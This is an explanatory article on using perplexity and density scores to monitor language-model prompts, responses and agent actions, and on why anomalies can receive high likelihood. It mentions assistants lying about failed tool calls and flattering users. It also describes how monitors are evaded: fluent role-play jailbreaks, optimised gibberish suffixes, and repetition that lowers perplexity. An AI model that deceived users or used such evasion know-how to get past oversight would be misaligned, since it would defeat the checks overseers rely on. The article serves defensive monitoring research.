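# Perplexity and density scores as monitors for anomalous language-model inputs and outputs

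## What perplexity and density scores measure

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and software agents, learn to do this by training to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. They write by sampling one piece at a time. An overseer can also use these probabilities to find prompts, responses or agent actions that are very improbable by the standards of ordinary traffic, and hold them for review. This doesn't require anyone to list the possible dangers beforehand.

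The more common safeguard is a guard model, a classifier that developers train on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. It can misclassify kinds of failure that are missing from its training examples. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness and tested anomaly scores as a supplement. An anomaly score is any number meant to be higher the less an item resembles reference data.

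Interest in detecting anomalies is much older than language models. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace it to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They point out that the definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much of it counts as marked. Perplexity and density are two ways to measure deviation, but whoever sets the threshold still has to choose how much is too much.

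### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, start from the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which a reader might complete with "blue" or "clear" but hardly with "refrigerator". A language model puts a number on this for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the numbers for the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens:

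$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. Long products of small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store, so software works with logarithms and adds them instead. The negative logarithm of one token's probability is its surprisal:

$$s_t=-\ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token that was certain to come has a surprisal of 0, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69 nats. The surprisals of a text sum to $-\ln P(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, which grows with length, so a long harmless letter would always look stranger than a short one. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of that effect. The result is the mean surprisal, and perplexity is its exponential:

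$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}s_t \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PPL}=e^{\bar{s}}$$

Take the sentence "The meeting starts at noon", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives the following (invented) probabilities.

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| meeting | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| starts | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
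| noon | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The probability of the sentence is the product, 0.00002. The surprisals add up to 10.82 nats, the mean surprisal is 2.16 nats, and the perplexity is $e^{2.16}$, or about 8.7. This means that, on average, the model predicted the sentence about as well as if it had been choosing among 8.7 equally likely tokens each time. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. If all three are equally likely, any text has a perplexity of 3. Under a model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89.

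Entropy belongs to the position and not to the token that turns up there. It is the surprisal one should expect before seeing the next token, averaged over everything the model considers possible:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}P(v\mid x_{<t})\,\ln P(v\mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose that after "The meeting starts at" the model assigns probability 0.4 to "nine", 0.3 to "ten", 0.2 to "two", 0.1 to "noon", and almost nothing to other words. The entropy, or average surprisal, is then 1.28 nats. "Noon" has a surprisal of 2.30 nats, about one nat above that average, which is an unremarkable difference. Comparing surprisal with entropy matters because some kinds of text are inherently hard to predict. In a list of passwords, for example, every character is expected to have high surprisal.

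A later draft of the same textbook chapter, *n gram language models*, connects the two quantities. Over a long enough text, mean surprisal approaches the cross-entropy between the source of the text and the model, which can never fall below the entropy of the source itself. This relation is approximate for natural language because the underlying theorem assumes a source whose statistics do not change over time. Even a perfect model would therefore give ordinary prose a perplexity well above 1, and the minimum would differ between recipes and poetry. The draft credits the term "perplexity" to the speech-recognition group around Fred Jelinek at IBM, which wanted a measure of how well a model predicts text. Low perplexity was a sign of a good model, whereas a monitor keeps the model fixed and treats high perplexity as a sign that the text may be anomalous.

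Averaging over tokens can hide an improbable token in a long text. Replacing "noon" with "giraffe", at a probability of 0.00001, raises the perplexity of the five-word sentence from 8.7 to about 55. In a hundred-token text that is otherwise as predictable as the original sentence, the same token raises the perplexity only to 9.6. Feng and colleagues encountered this dilution in conversations where an assistant lies about a failed function call, because only a small share of the tokens is unusual. The usual remedy is windowed perplexity, which takes the highest value over short stretches.

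### Densities over continuous vectors

A density score measures how concentrated the reference data are around a point. For text, the point is usually an internal representation, a vector of several thousand numbers that a model computes while making a prediction. Texts that a model processes in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. Feng and colleagues, for example, collected these vectors for safe conversations, fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to them, and scored each new conversation by its Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from the centre of the distribution, scaled by how much the reference data vary in each direction. A larger distance means a lower density under the fitted distribution.

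Probabilities of token sequences and densities of vectors look alike in formulas but behave differently. There are countably many token sequences, each has a probability of its own between 0 and 1, and the probabilities sum to 1. Renumbering the vocabulary changes nothing. With continuous vectors, the probability of hitting any exact point is zero. A density gives the probability per unit of volume near the point, it can exceed 1, and it depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build their argument on the rule for changing coordinates by an invertible function $f$:

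$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

The factor on the right measures how far $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. For example, if $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere and no point is more unusual than another. Replacing $x$ with $x^2$ loses no information, but it changes the density to 5 at the point that was 0.1 and to about 0.56 at the point that was 0.9, so the first point now looks nine times as typical as the second.

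Token probabilities avoid this problem but have a related one. Le Lan and Dinh note that the probabilities depend on how we choose to split text into tokens. Jurafsky and Martin add that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary.

### From a score to a monitor

Using a score as a monitor requires choosing reference data, a scoring model and a threshold. The monitor scores each new item and flags it if the score lies beyond the threshold. The response to a flag is chosen separately. The system may refuse the request, block the answer or queue the item for a person to read.

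What counts as normal depends on the reference data. Jurafsky and Martin trained simple language models on Shakespeare and others on the *Wall Street Journal*. Both corpora are English, but the sentences generated by the two sets of models share almost no phrases, and a model trained on one corpus is nearly useless for predicting the other. A monitor that used the *Wall Street Journal* as its reference data would therefore flag *King Lear* as anomalous.

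The scoring model, which supplies the probabilities or representations, can be different from the model being monitored. Different scoring models give the same text different scores. On a test set of 1.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report perplexities of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that uses the preceding word, and 109 for one that uses the preceding two. A threshold of 150 would flag that text under the first two models but not the third. Scoring models also assign artificially high probabilities to texts that were in their training data.

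Feng and colleagues put the pieces together as follows. They fine-tuned a pretrained model to predict whole safe conversations, so that the reference data entered the score through the model's own parameters. They then scored 2,160 further safe conversations from the same source and placed the threshold $t_\alpha$ so that only a share $\alpha$ of them lay above it:

$$P_{x\sim\text{safe}}\big(S(x)>t_\alpha\big)=\alpha$$

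With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the main setting, about 22 of the 2,160 conversations trigger a false alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a monitor flags, here 1% by construction. Recall is the share of true cases that it flags, which in this benchmark is the share of misaligned conversations that score above the same threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate.

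Studies also differ in what they count as a true case. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention in research on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data from a different source than the reference data, and counts any OOD item, dangerous or not. Feng and colleagues count only misaligned conversations, and their 1% false-positive rate holds only for safe conversations similar to those used in calibration. A monitor can meet that rate and still flag a much larger share of other harmless traffic.

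To summarize performance in one figure without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. Paplhám and colleagues describe it equivalently as the chance that a random anomalous item scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose three normal prompts have perplexities of 5, 8 and 12, and two anomalous ones have 10 and 40. The anomalous prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5. A threshold of 20 would catch one of the two anomalies with no false alarms, while a threshold of 9 would catch both but also flag one of the three normal prompts.

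A monitor with a high AUROC can still be unusable. If 5% of normal items score above every anomaly and the other 95% score below every anomaly, the AUROC is 0.95, but the recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warned that AUROC is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other. Most traffic has this imbalance because harm is rare.

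### What a monitor can score

The simplest target is the prompt. A system scores the user's message before the main model answers, and can stop there.

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, also read text that their users did not write. An email or web page may contain instructions that a third party planted to hijack the agent. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter against such attacks at Google DeepMind. They scored only the part of the context that an attacker could control, such as the retrieved email, which keeps a long, innocent conversation from diluting the effect of a short, strange insertion on the score. They set the threshold using a collection of benign emails. They expect the filter to add little or no computation if implemented well, since the model already computes the necessary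 probabilities.

For a response $y$ of $m$ tokens, the natural quantity is its mean surprisal given the prompt $x$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}-\ln P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The sum covers only the response, but every term depends on the prompt. "I have deleted the file" is an ordinary reply to a request to delete a file but a strange reply to a request to summarise it. The MOOD benchmark of Feng and colleagues separates unusual prompts from unusual responses. Four of its seven collections of misaligned conversations have unusual prompts, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse). The other three pair familiar prompts with unusual responses, such as extreme flattery. The choice of scoring model matters most for unusual responses. A model samples its responses from its own probabilities, so it usually assigns fairly high probability to what it writes,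 including lies. A separate model trained only on safe conversations may assign the same response a much lower probability.

A monitor can also score an agent's actions, because a tool call or command is a string of tokens that follows from the task and the results so far. It can score a single step or the whole trajectory, which is the sequence of thoughts, tool calls and results. Sending one email is routine for an office assistant, but sending two hundred after a request to summarise one is unusual, even though each email may be ordinary on its own.

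The largest unit to score is a batch of traffic. An average over many items fluctuates less than a single item does. If the mean surprisal of individual prompts has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard deviation of 0.05. A shift of 0.2 nats is therefore too small to detect in one prompt but is four standard deviations for the batch. The shift can also be downwards, as when an account sends the same bland request a thousand times. However, a flag on a batch doesn't identify which items caused it.

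### Unusual and harmful

All of these scores measure whether an item is unusual, but the overseer wants to know whether it is harmful. Feng and colleagues express the difference as two questions, "is this safe?" for a guard model and "is this something I've seen before?" for an OOD detector. Some work explicitly assumes that the answers coincide. *Trust The Typical* (2026), for example, treats safe prompts as the reference distribution and whatever lies outside it as harmful.

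Bayes' rule shows what the bet involves. Let $g(x)$ be the probability of an item among harmless traffic, $h(x)$ its probability among harmful traffic, and $\pi$ the share of traffic that is harmful. Then

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,h(x)}{\pi\,h(x)+(1-\pi)\,g(x)}$$

A perplexity or density score based on safe reference data estimates only $g$. A low $g$ is a reason for suspicion only if $h$ is higher.

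Adding a perplexity score can make a monitor flag harmless text. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and tested them on monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. With thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone flagged none of the translations, but adding a perplexity score raised the rate to 10.9%. Shi and colleagues expect similar trouble with computer code, web addresses and mathematics, which tend to have high perplexity.

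One example of a harmful item that looks ordinary is a request that the model play a fictional chemist with no safety filters and narrate, in character, how the villain of a novel goes about his work. Here $g$ is fairly high, because people do ask for stories about villains, but $h$ is much higher. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts in this fluent style from more than 40 public sources, and report that their perplexity is at or below the range of benign prompts. Any perplexity threshold low enough to catch such prompts would also discard most benign prompts.

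The two errors need different fixes. Once a developer has checked that an oddity is harmless, they can add examples of it to the reference data so that it counts as normal, and Feng and colleagues rely on this to keep false alarms down. Adding harmless data won't make the villain story look strange, so a monitor needs some estimate of $h$ to catch it. Paplhám and colleagues restate the classical result that the best possible detector thresholds the probability ratio $h(x)/g(x)$, but estimating the numerator takes examples of the harmful traffic or a good guess at what it looks like. Anomaly scores were attractive because they seemed to need neither.

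## Why anomalous data can receive a high likelihood

Likelihood is the probability or density that a model assigns to a piece of data, so high likelihood means low surprisal. An anomaly score based on likelihood is useful only if anomalous items get lower likelihoods than normal ones. In 2018, two research groups found image models that assigned higher likelihoods to anomalous items than to normal ones.

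### The 2018 discovery

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained image models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood of unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and of pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. A person can easily tell the two kinds of image apart. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow uses an invertible function to convert an image into a vector of the same length, so the change-of-variables formula gives an exact density for the image.

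They reported surprisal in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), averaged over the 3,072 colour values in an image. This average corresponds to mean surprisal per token in a language model. They repeated the test with FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, unseen photographs | 3.464 |
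| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | images of constant colour | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, unseen pictures | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

A gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over a whole image. Nearly the whole range of SVHN scores lay on the high-likelihood side, so outliers did not cause the gap. Neither stopping training early nor averaging five separately trained models helped. The effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on SVHN house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood.

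The same reversal appeared in two other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel's value from the pixels before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently found the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal with Glow.

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation based on variance. The two collections have nearly the same average image, but SVHN pixels vary less around it. Summed over all positions, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. If the log-density curves downwards from a peak near the average image, data that stay closer to the peak score higher. Approximating the log-density around the average image $x_0$ gives

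$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ln p(x)]\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\ln p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

where $q$ is the SVHN source, $p^*$ the CIFAR-10 source, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of each. With a negative curvature and a smaller $\Sigma_q$, the right-hand side is positive. The full derivation covers only a restricted form of Glow, but it led to a prediction that the group could test. Greying an image shrinks its variance, and greyed images did receive higher likelihoods.

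More recent work confirms that the problem is large. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024), a flow trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN with an AUROC of only 0.063, and a diffusion model reached 0.064. The flow trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.987. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) also reports higher likelihoods for SVHN from Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of faces. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists the reversal as a limit on likelihood-based detection. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) seeks to explain why the reversal is rare in tabular data.

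### A simple source can beat the training data

The most general explanation takes two lines of algebra. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from data drawn from a source $q$ and scored by a model $p$. Writing $\ln p(x)$ as $\ln q(x)-\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ and averaging over the source gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\ln p(x)]=\sum_x q(x)\ln q(x)-\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=-H(q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

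Mean surprisal is therefore the source's entropy $H(q)$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the extra surprisal from using $p$ in place of the true source. Only the divergence reflects how foreign the data are to the model, but the monitor measures the sum.

The following invented figures, in nats per token, show what can go wrong.

| Source | Entropy | Divergence from the model | Mean surprisal | Perplexity |
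|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| Simple, anomalous text | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Varied, harmless text | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 24.5 |

The anomalous text diverges from the model eight times as much as ordinary traffic does, yet its perplexity is lower. Its divergence would have to exceed 1.2 nats before its mean surprisal rose above ordinary traffic's 2.2 nats. A perplexity threshold would therefore flag ordinary traffic first, even though the model fits it fairly well. A better model wouldn't solve this, because even if it modelled ordinary traffic perfectly, that traffic's mean surprisal would still be 2.1 nats, and the anomalous text's could still be lower.

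These are averages, but a monitor scores single items. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often a single anomalous item has the higher likelihood. Suppose the anomalous source's mean log-likelihood is higher by $\mu$, and the difference in log-likelihood between one random item from each source has variance $\sigma^2$. Then the anomalous item has the higher likelihood with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.4. If the mean surprisal of single texts has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both sources, $\sigma^2$ is 0.02 and the bound is 0.875. A monitor that flags high perplexity would then have an AUROC of at most 0.125.

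The account fits the known direction of the effect, since photographs of animals and vehicles are more varied than house numbers, and an image of constant colour has almost no entropy. It also helps explain why likelihood ratios can do better, because the entropy of the incoming data cancels out in the ratio. But Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not compare the sizes of the two terms experimentally, because entropy is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data.

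In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) disturbed each image before scoring it, more strongly the less it resembled a stored set of normal images. This raised the entropy of the anomalous images and restored the expected order of likelihoods. The order stayed correct even when the flow model received only noise in place of the image, which supports the claim that entropy drives the scores. It also suggests that the comparison with stored images detected the anomalies, since the noise carried no other information about the image.

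### Coordinates and thin regions

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density cannot guarantee that anomalies will be detected, even if the model is perfect and the data have only one dimension. They assume that whether an event is anomalous does not depend on the units or coordinates used to record it. Density does depend on them. In the earlier example, squaring a coordinate made equal densities unequal, and a change of coordinates can also make unequal densities equal.

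Suppose a sensor reading has some values that are common and others that are rare. Replace every reading by its percentile. Every percentile is equally common, so the density is 1 everywhere and no reading stands out. Le Lan and Dinh extend this construction to many dimensions. They also prove that one can choose coordinates to give every point any density one likes, within mild conditions. If $s(x)$ is the density wanted at $x$, it is enough to stretch the space around $x$ by a factor of $p_X(x)/s(x)$:

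$$p_X(x)\left(\frac{p_X(x)}{s(x)}\right)^{-1}=s(x)$$

The problem remains even if the overall distribution is not allowed to change. The paper's second proposition shows that, in two or more dimensions, there is a reversible transformation that leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was but swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly.

Le Lan and Dinh concede that engineers rarely choose coordinates to defeat their own detector, but reply that nobody chooses them to suit the detector either. Camera sensors, image processing and downsampling all transform the data before they reach a model. This is a fair argument against expecting a guarantee of detection, but it doesn't predict which anomalies will receive a high likelihood, or give a reason why house numbers should score higher than photographs rather than the reverse.

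Kamkari and colleagues tried to explain why a model trained on photographs may give images of house numbers a higher density than photographs, yet never generate house numbers when sampled. They argue that a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if its volume is tiny.

They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussian distributions in three dimensions. The normal data form a thin sheet, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third. The anomalous region is a thread, with $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. A share $\delta$ of the probability belongs to the thread. The ratio of the densities at the two centres is

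$$\frac{p(\mu_{\text{out}})}{p(\mu_{\text{in}})}=\frac{\delta/(\sigma\varepsilon^2)}{(1-\delta)/(\sigma^2\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{\delta\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.001$, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet, although only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Data can vary in two directions on the sheet but only one on the thread. Kamkari and colleagues call the number of these directions the local intrinsic dimension, and propose that simple images such as house numbers lie where it is low.

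This suggests flagging an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local dimension is low. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the combined rule raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.063 to 0.936 for the flow and from 0.064 to 0.944 for the diffusion model. On CelebA faces, the flow's AUROC rose only from 0.391 to 0.655. These figures assume the best pair of thresholds at each false-positive rate, which no one could choose without examples of the anomalies. They still show that local dimension provides information that likelihood doesn't.

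### Where the explanations disagree

Researchers disagree about whether the normal and anomalous sources overlap. Kamkari and colleagues think it very plausible that no picture could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and they object that the entropy and coordinate arguments assume overlap. Without overlap, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every SVHN image a density of zero. The divergence would then be infinite, and no difference in entropy could offset it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and accept that poor model fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the sources are separate, because adding even a little Gaussian noise to either would make them overlap.

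*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) also rejects the assumption of overlap. Kamkari and colleagues describe it as attributing the failures to poor fit, and they give a strong argument against that explanation. A flow trained on FashionMNIST assigned higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to images it had generated itself. Poor fit to the training data can't explain this result, because the flow's density is by definition correct for images sampled from the flow.

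Some explanations apply only to certain types of model. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute part of the effect to forcing data with several clusters into a single bell-shaped distribution. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, use the entropy decomposition in their detector but describe the ultimate cause of the paradox as unresolved. Better scoring models should fix the problem if poor fit causes it, but won't if the entropy explanation is correct.

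The entropy explanation applies unchanged to text, because its derivation works for sums over discrete items such as tokens as well as for integrals.

The coordinate argument applies only loosely to language models, because renumbering tokens doesn't change their probabilities. But the choice of tokens is still arbitrary, and so is the choice of which texts count as the same item. Suppose people phrase one request in 1,000 equally common ways and another, equally frequent request in only one way. Each wording of the first request then has a surprisal $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, higher than the wording of the second, although the two requests are equally ordinary.

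Token sequences have no volume, so the argument about thin regions applies to them only if we count sequences instead of measuring volume. If ordinary texts of 100 tokens average 2.2 nats per token, a typical one has a probability of about $e^{-220}$. Suppose there are also 1,000 highly repetitive texts with a probability of $e^{-50}$ each. Each is far more probable than a typical ordinary text, but together they have a probability below one in $10^{18}$, so random sampling would practically never produce one. Choi and colleagues make the same point with a Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, where the density is highest at the centre but nearly all samples lie about 28 units away. Typicality tests build on this observation. Vectors of internal representations are continuous, so both the coordinate argument and the argument about thin regions apply directly to density scores over them.

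### Repetition lowers perplexity

The best-documented case in text is repetition. Writers hardly ever repeat a whole sentence immediately. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu et al., 2022) puts the rate at 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Yet language models of the time often fell into loops when they always chose the most probable next token, which means the loops had high probability.

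To find out why, Xu and colleagues trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103 and gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times. The test set had 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. They compared each token's probability with its probability in the first copy. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the second "oranges" with the first. After one repetition, more than 90% of token probabilities had risen in all three sets. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they reached a ceiling, and they rose fastest for sentences that were already probable. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut, copying whatever came next in an earlier passage when the preceding words match it.

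Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same effect in larger models, OPT (up to 30 billion parameters) and LLaMA (up to 65 billion). When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1, so its surprisal fell from 3.5 nats to nearly zero. Repeated sentences of random tokens also reached probabilities close to 1. Xu and colleagues had earlier seen a weaker effect on random tokens, and Yan and colleagues suggest that model size and the amount of training data explain the difference. A single token shared between otherwise random sentences was enough to start the effect. The effect grew with model size, so a larger scoring model may be more prone to this failure.

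Researchers have traced the high likelihood that models give repeated sentences to a pattern in ordinary writing. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. An article that has mentioned a river three times will probably mention it a fourth time, and a model trained to predict such articles learns this. The model then extends the pattern to whole sentences, although human writers don't repeat sentences this way.

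The entropy decomposition fits this result. Once a loop has started, its next token is almost certain, so the source has an entropy near zero. Suppose a text consists of ten copies of a string of random tokens. The first copy has a mean surprisal of 10 nats per token, which is a perplexity of about 22,000, and the other nine average 0.5 nats. The mean over the whole text is then 1.45 nats and the perplexity is 4.3, less than half that of the ordinary traffic in the earlier example. Windowed perplexity would still catch the first copy, but it would catch nothing if the repeated sentence were an ordinary one. An agent stuck on one failed command would look more normal with every attempt.

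*Align-SLM* (2024), a paper on training models to continue spoken language, notes that naively repeated phrases get an extremely low perplexity. Its training procedure therefore measures the share of two-word sequences that recur in each candidate continuation and excludes the most repetitive candidates before selecting the one with the lowest perplexity. A monitor could use a similar check alongside its perplexity score.

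The feedback loop is still present in recent speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it hadn't occurred and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. Both models repeated the word more often when it was inserted more times, and the effect was stronger in PersonaPlex. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but it didn't measure perplexity, so it doesn't show how far a monitor's score would fall. The direct measurements of token probability, by Xu and Yan and their colleagues, are from 2022 and 2023.

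### Shifts of style and shifts of meaning

Besides repetition, the kind of anomaly also affects the likelihood a text receives. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways a text can differ from the reference data. In a background shift, the style, genre or domain changes, for example from film reviews to restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, the content relevant to the task changes, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

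They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on each reference collection and used its perplexity as the anomaly score. For comparison, they trained a classifier, RoBERTa, on each collection's task and treated low confidence in its answers as a sign of anomaly. The table gives some of their AUROCs. MNLI and RTE are collections of sentence pairs, and the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first.

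| Reference data | Anomalous data | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| MNLI | RTE, from another domain | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopedia entries of four classes | Entries of other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 |
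| MNLI | Pairs with "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| MNLI | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Perplexity beat the classifier's score in 11 of the 12 comparisons with a background shift and lost both with a semantic shift. This is because every token contributes to perplexity, and in most texts far more tokens reflect genre and style than carry the decisive content, whereas training pushes the classifier to disregard whatever doesn't affect the answer. The results come from small 2021 models and include only two semantic comparisons, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models, but the reasoning doesn't depend on model size.

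Because perplexity is sensitive to style, it can flag inputs that the classifier handles well. The classifier trained on short film reviews was 93.8% accurate on them and 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews, yet perplexity separated the two collections almost perfectly.

The last two rows of the table show the paradox in text, using sentence pairs with heavy repetition. In the antonym set, the second sentence largely repeats the first with one word replaced by its opposite. An AUROC of 0.045 means that perplexity rated the anomalous pair as more normal than the normal one in more than 95% of comparisons. Yet Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier on examples of these anomalies, and it reached 0.973. Smaller changes were also hard to detect by perplexity. Adding "and true is true" once gave an AUROC of 0.424, and adding a short phrase with a negation gave 0.445.

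Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to evade a detector based on a language model. Flagging unusually low perplexity instead of unusually high perplexity would raise the detection score on the antonym set from 0.045 to 0.955, but it would lower the score on Yelp reviews from 0.987 to 0.013.

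## Perplexity filters for unreadable attack strings

An optimised suffix is a string that an automated search appends to a request to make a model comply instead of refusing. Most of these suffixes look like jumbles of word fragments, punctuation and scraps of code. Any ordinary language model assigns such text very low probability, so perplexity filters catch this kind of attack best. Most tests of these filters use suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

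### Why automated search leaves gibberish

GCG alters the string little by little and keeps the changes that make the desired answer more probable. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) points out that this objective doesn't reward fluency or grammar. Readable strings are also very rare among the candidates. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary prose offers the equivalent of 20 plausible choices at each position, only about $10^{26}$ of those strings read like prose, so a search that doesn't select for readability will almost never end on one.

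Gibberish can also be better than prose at eliciting a chosen output. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find 20-token prompts that would make Llama 2 and Vicuna, two families of open chat models, reproduce a given sentence. Their 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of toxic strings. With the Llama 2 models, the gibberish prompts made the target sentence more probable than natural prompts did. This happened with harmless targets too, so the effect isn't specific to jailbreaks. Removing a single token from the gibberish prompts cut their success rate to below 20%.

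### Perplexity of the whole prompt

The simplest filter computes the perplexity of the entire prompt and flags the prompt if that perplexity exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested this soon after GCG appeared. They generated 1,407 attack prompts against Vicuna-7B and scored them with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Excluding those that still carried the search's placeholder suffix, a row of exclamation marks, all of them scored above 200.

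For comparison, Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections, including reading-comprehension questions, conversations with GPT-4 and Python tasks. Some of these had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. The best single threshold was 997, but they concluded that any filter based on perplexity alone would reject too many legitimate prompts.

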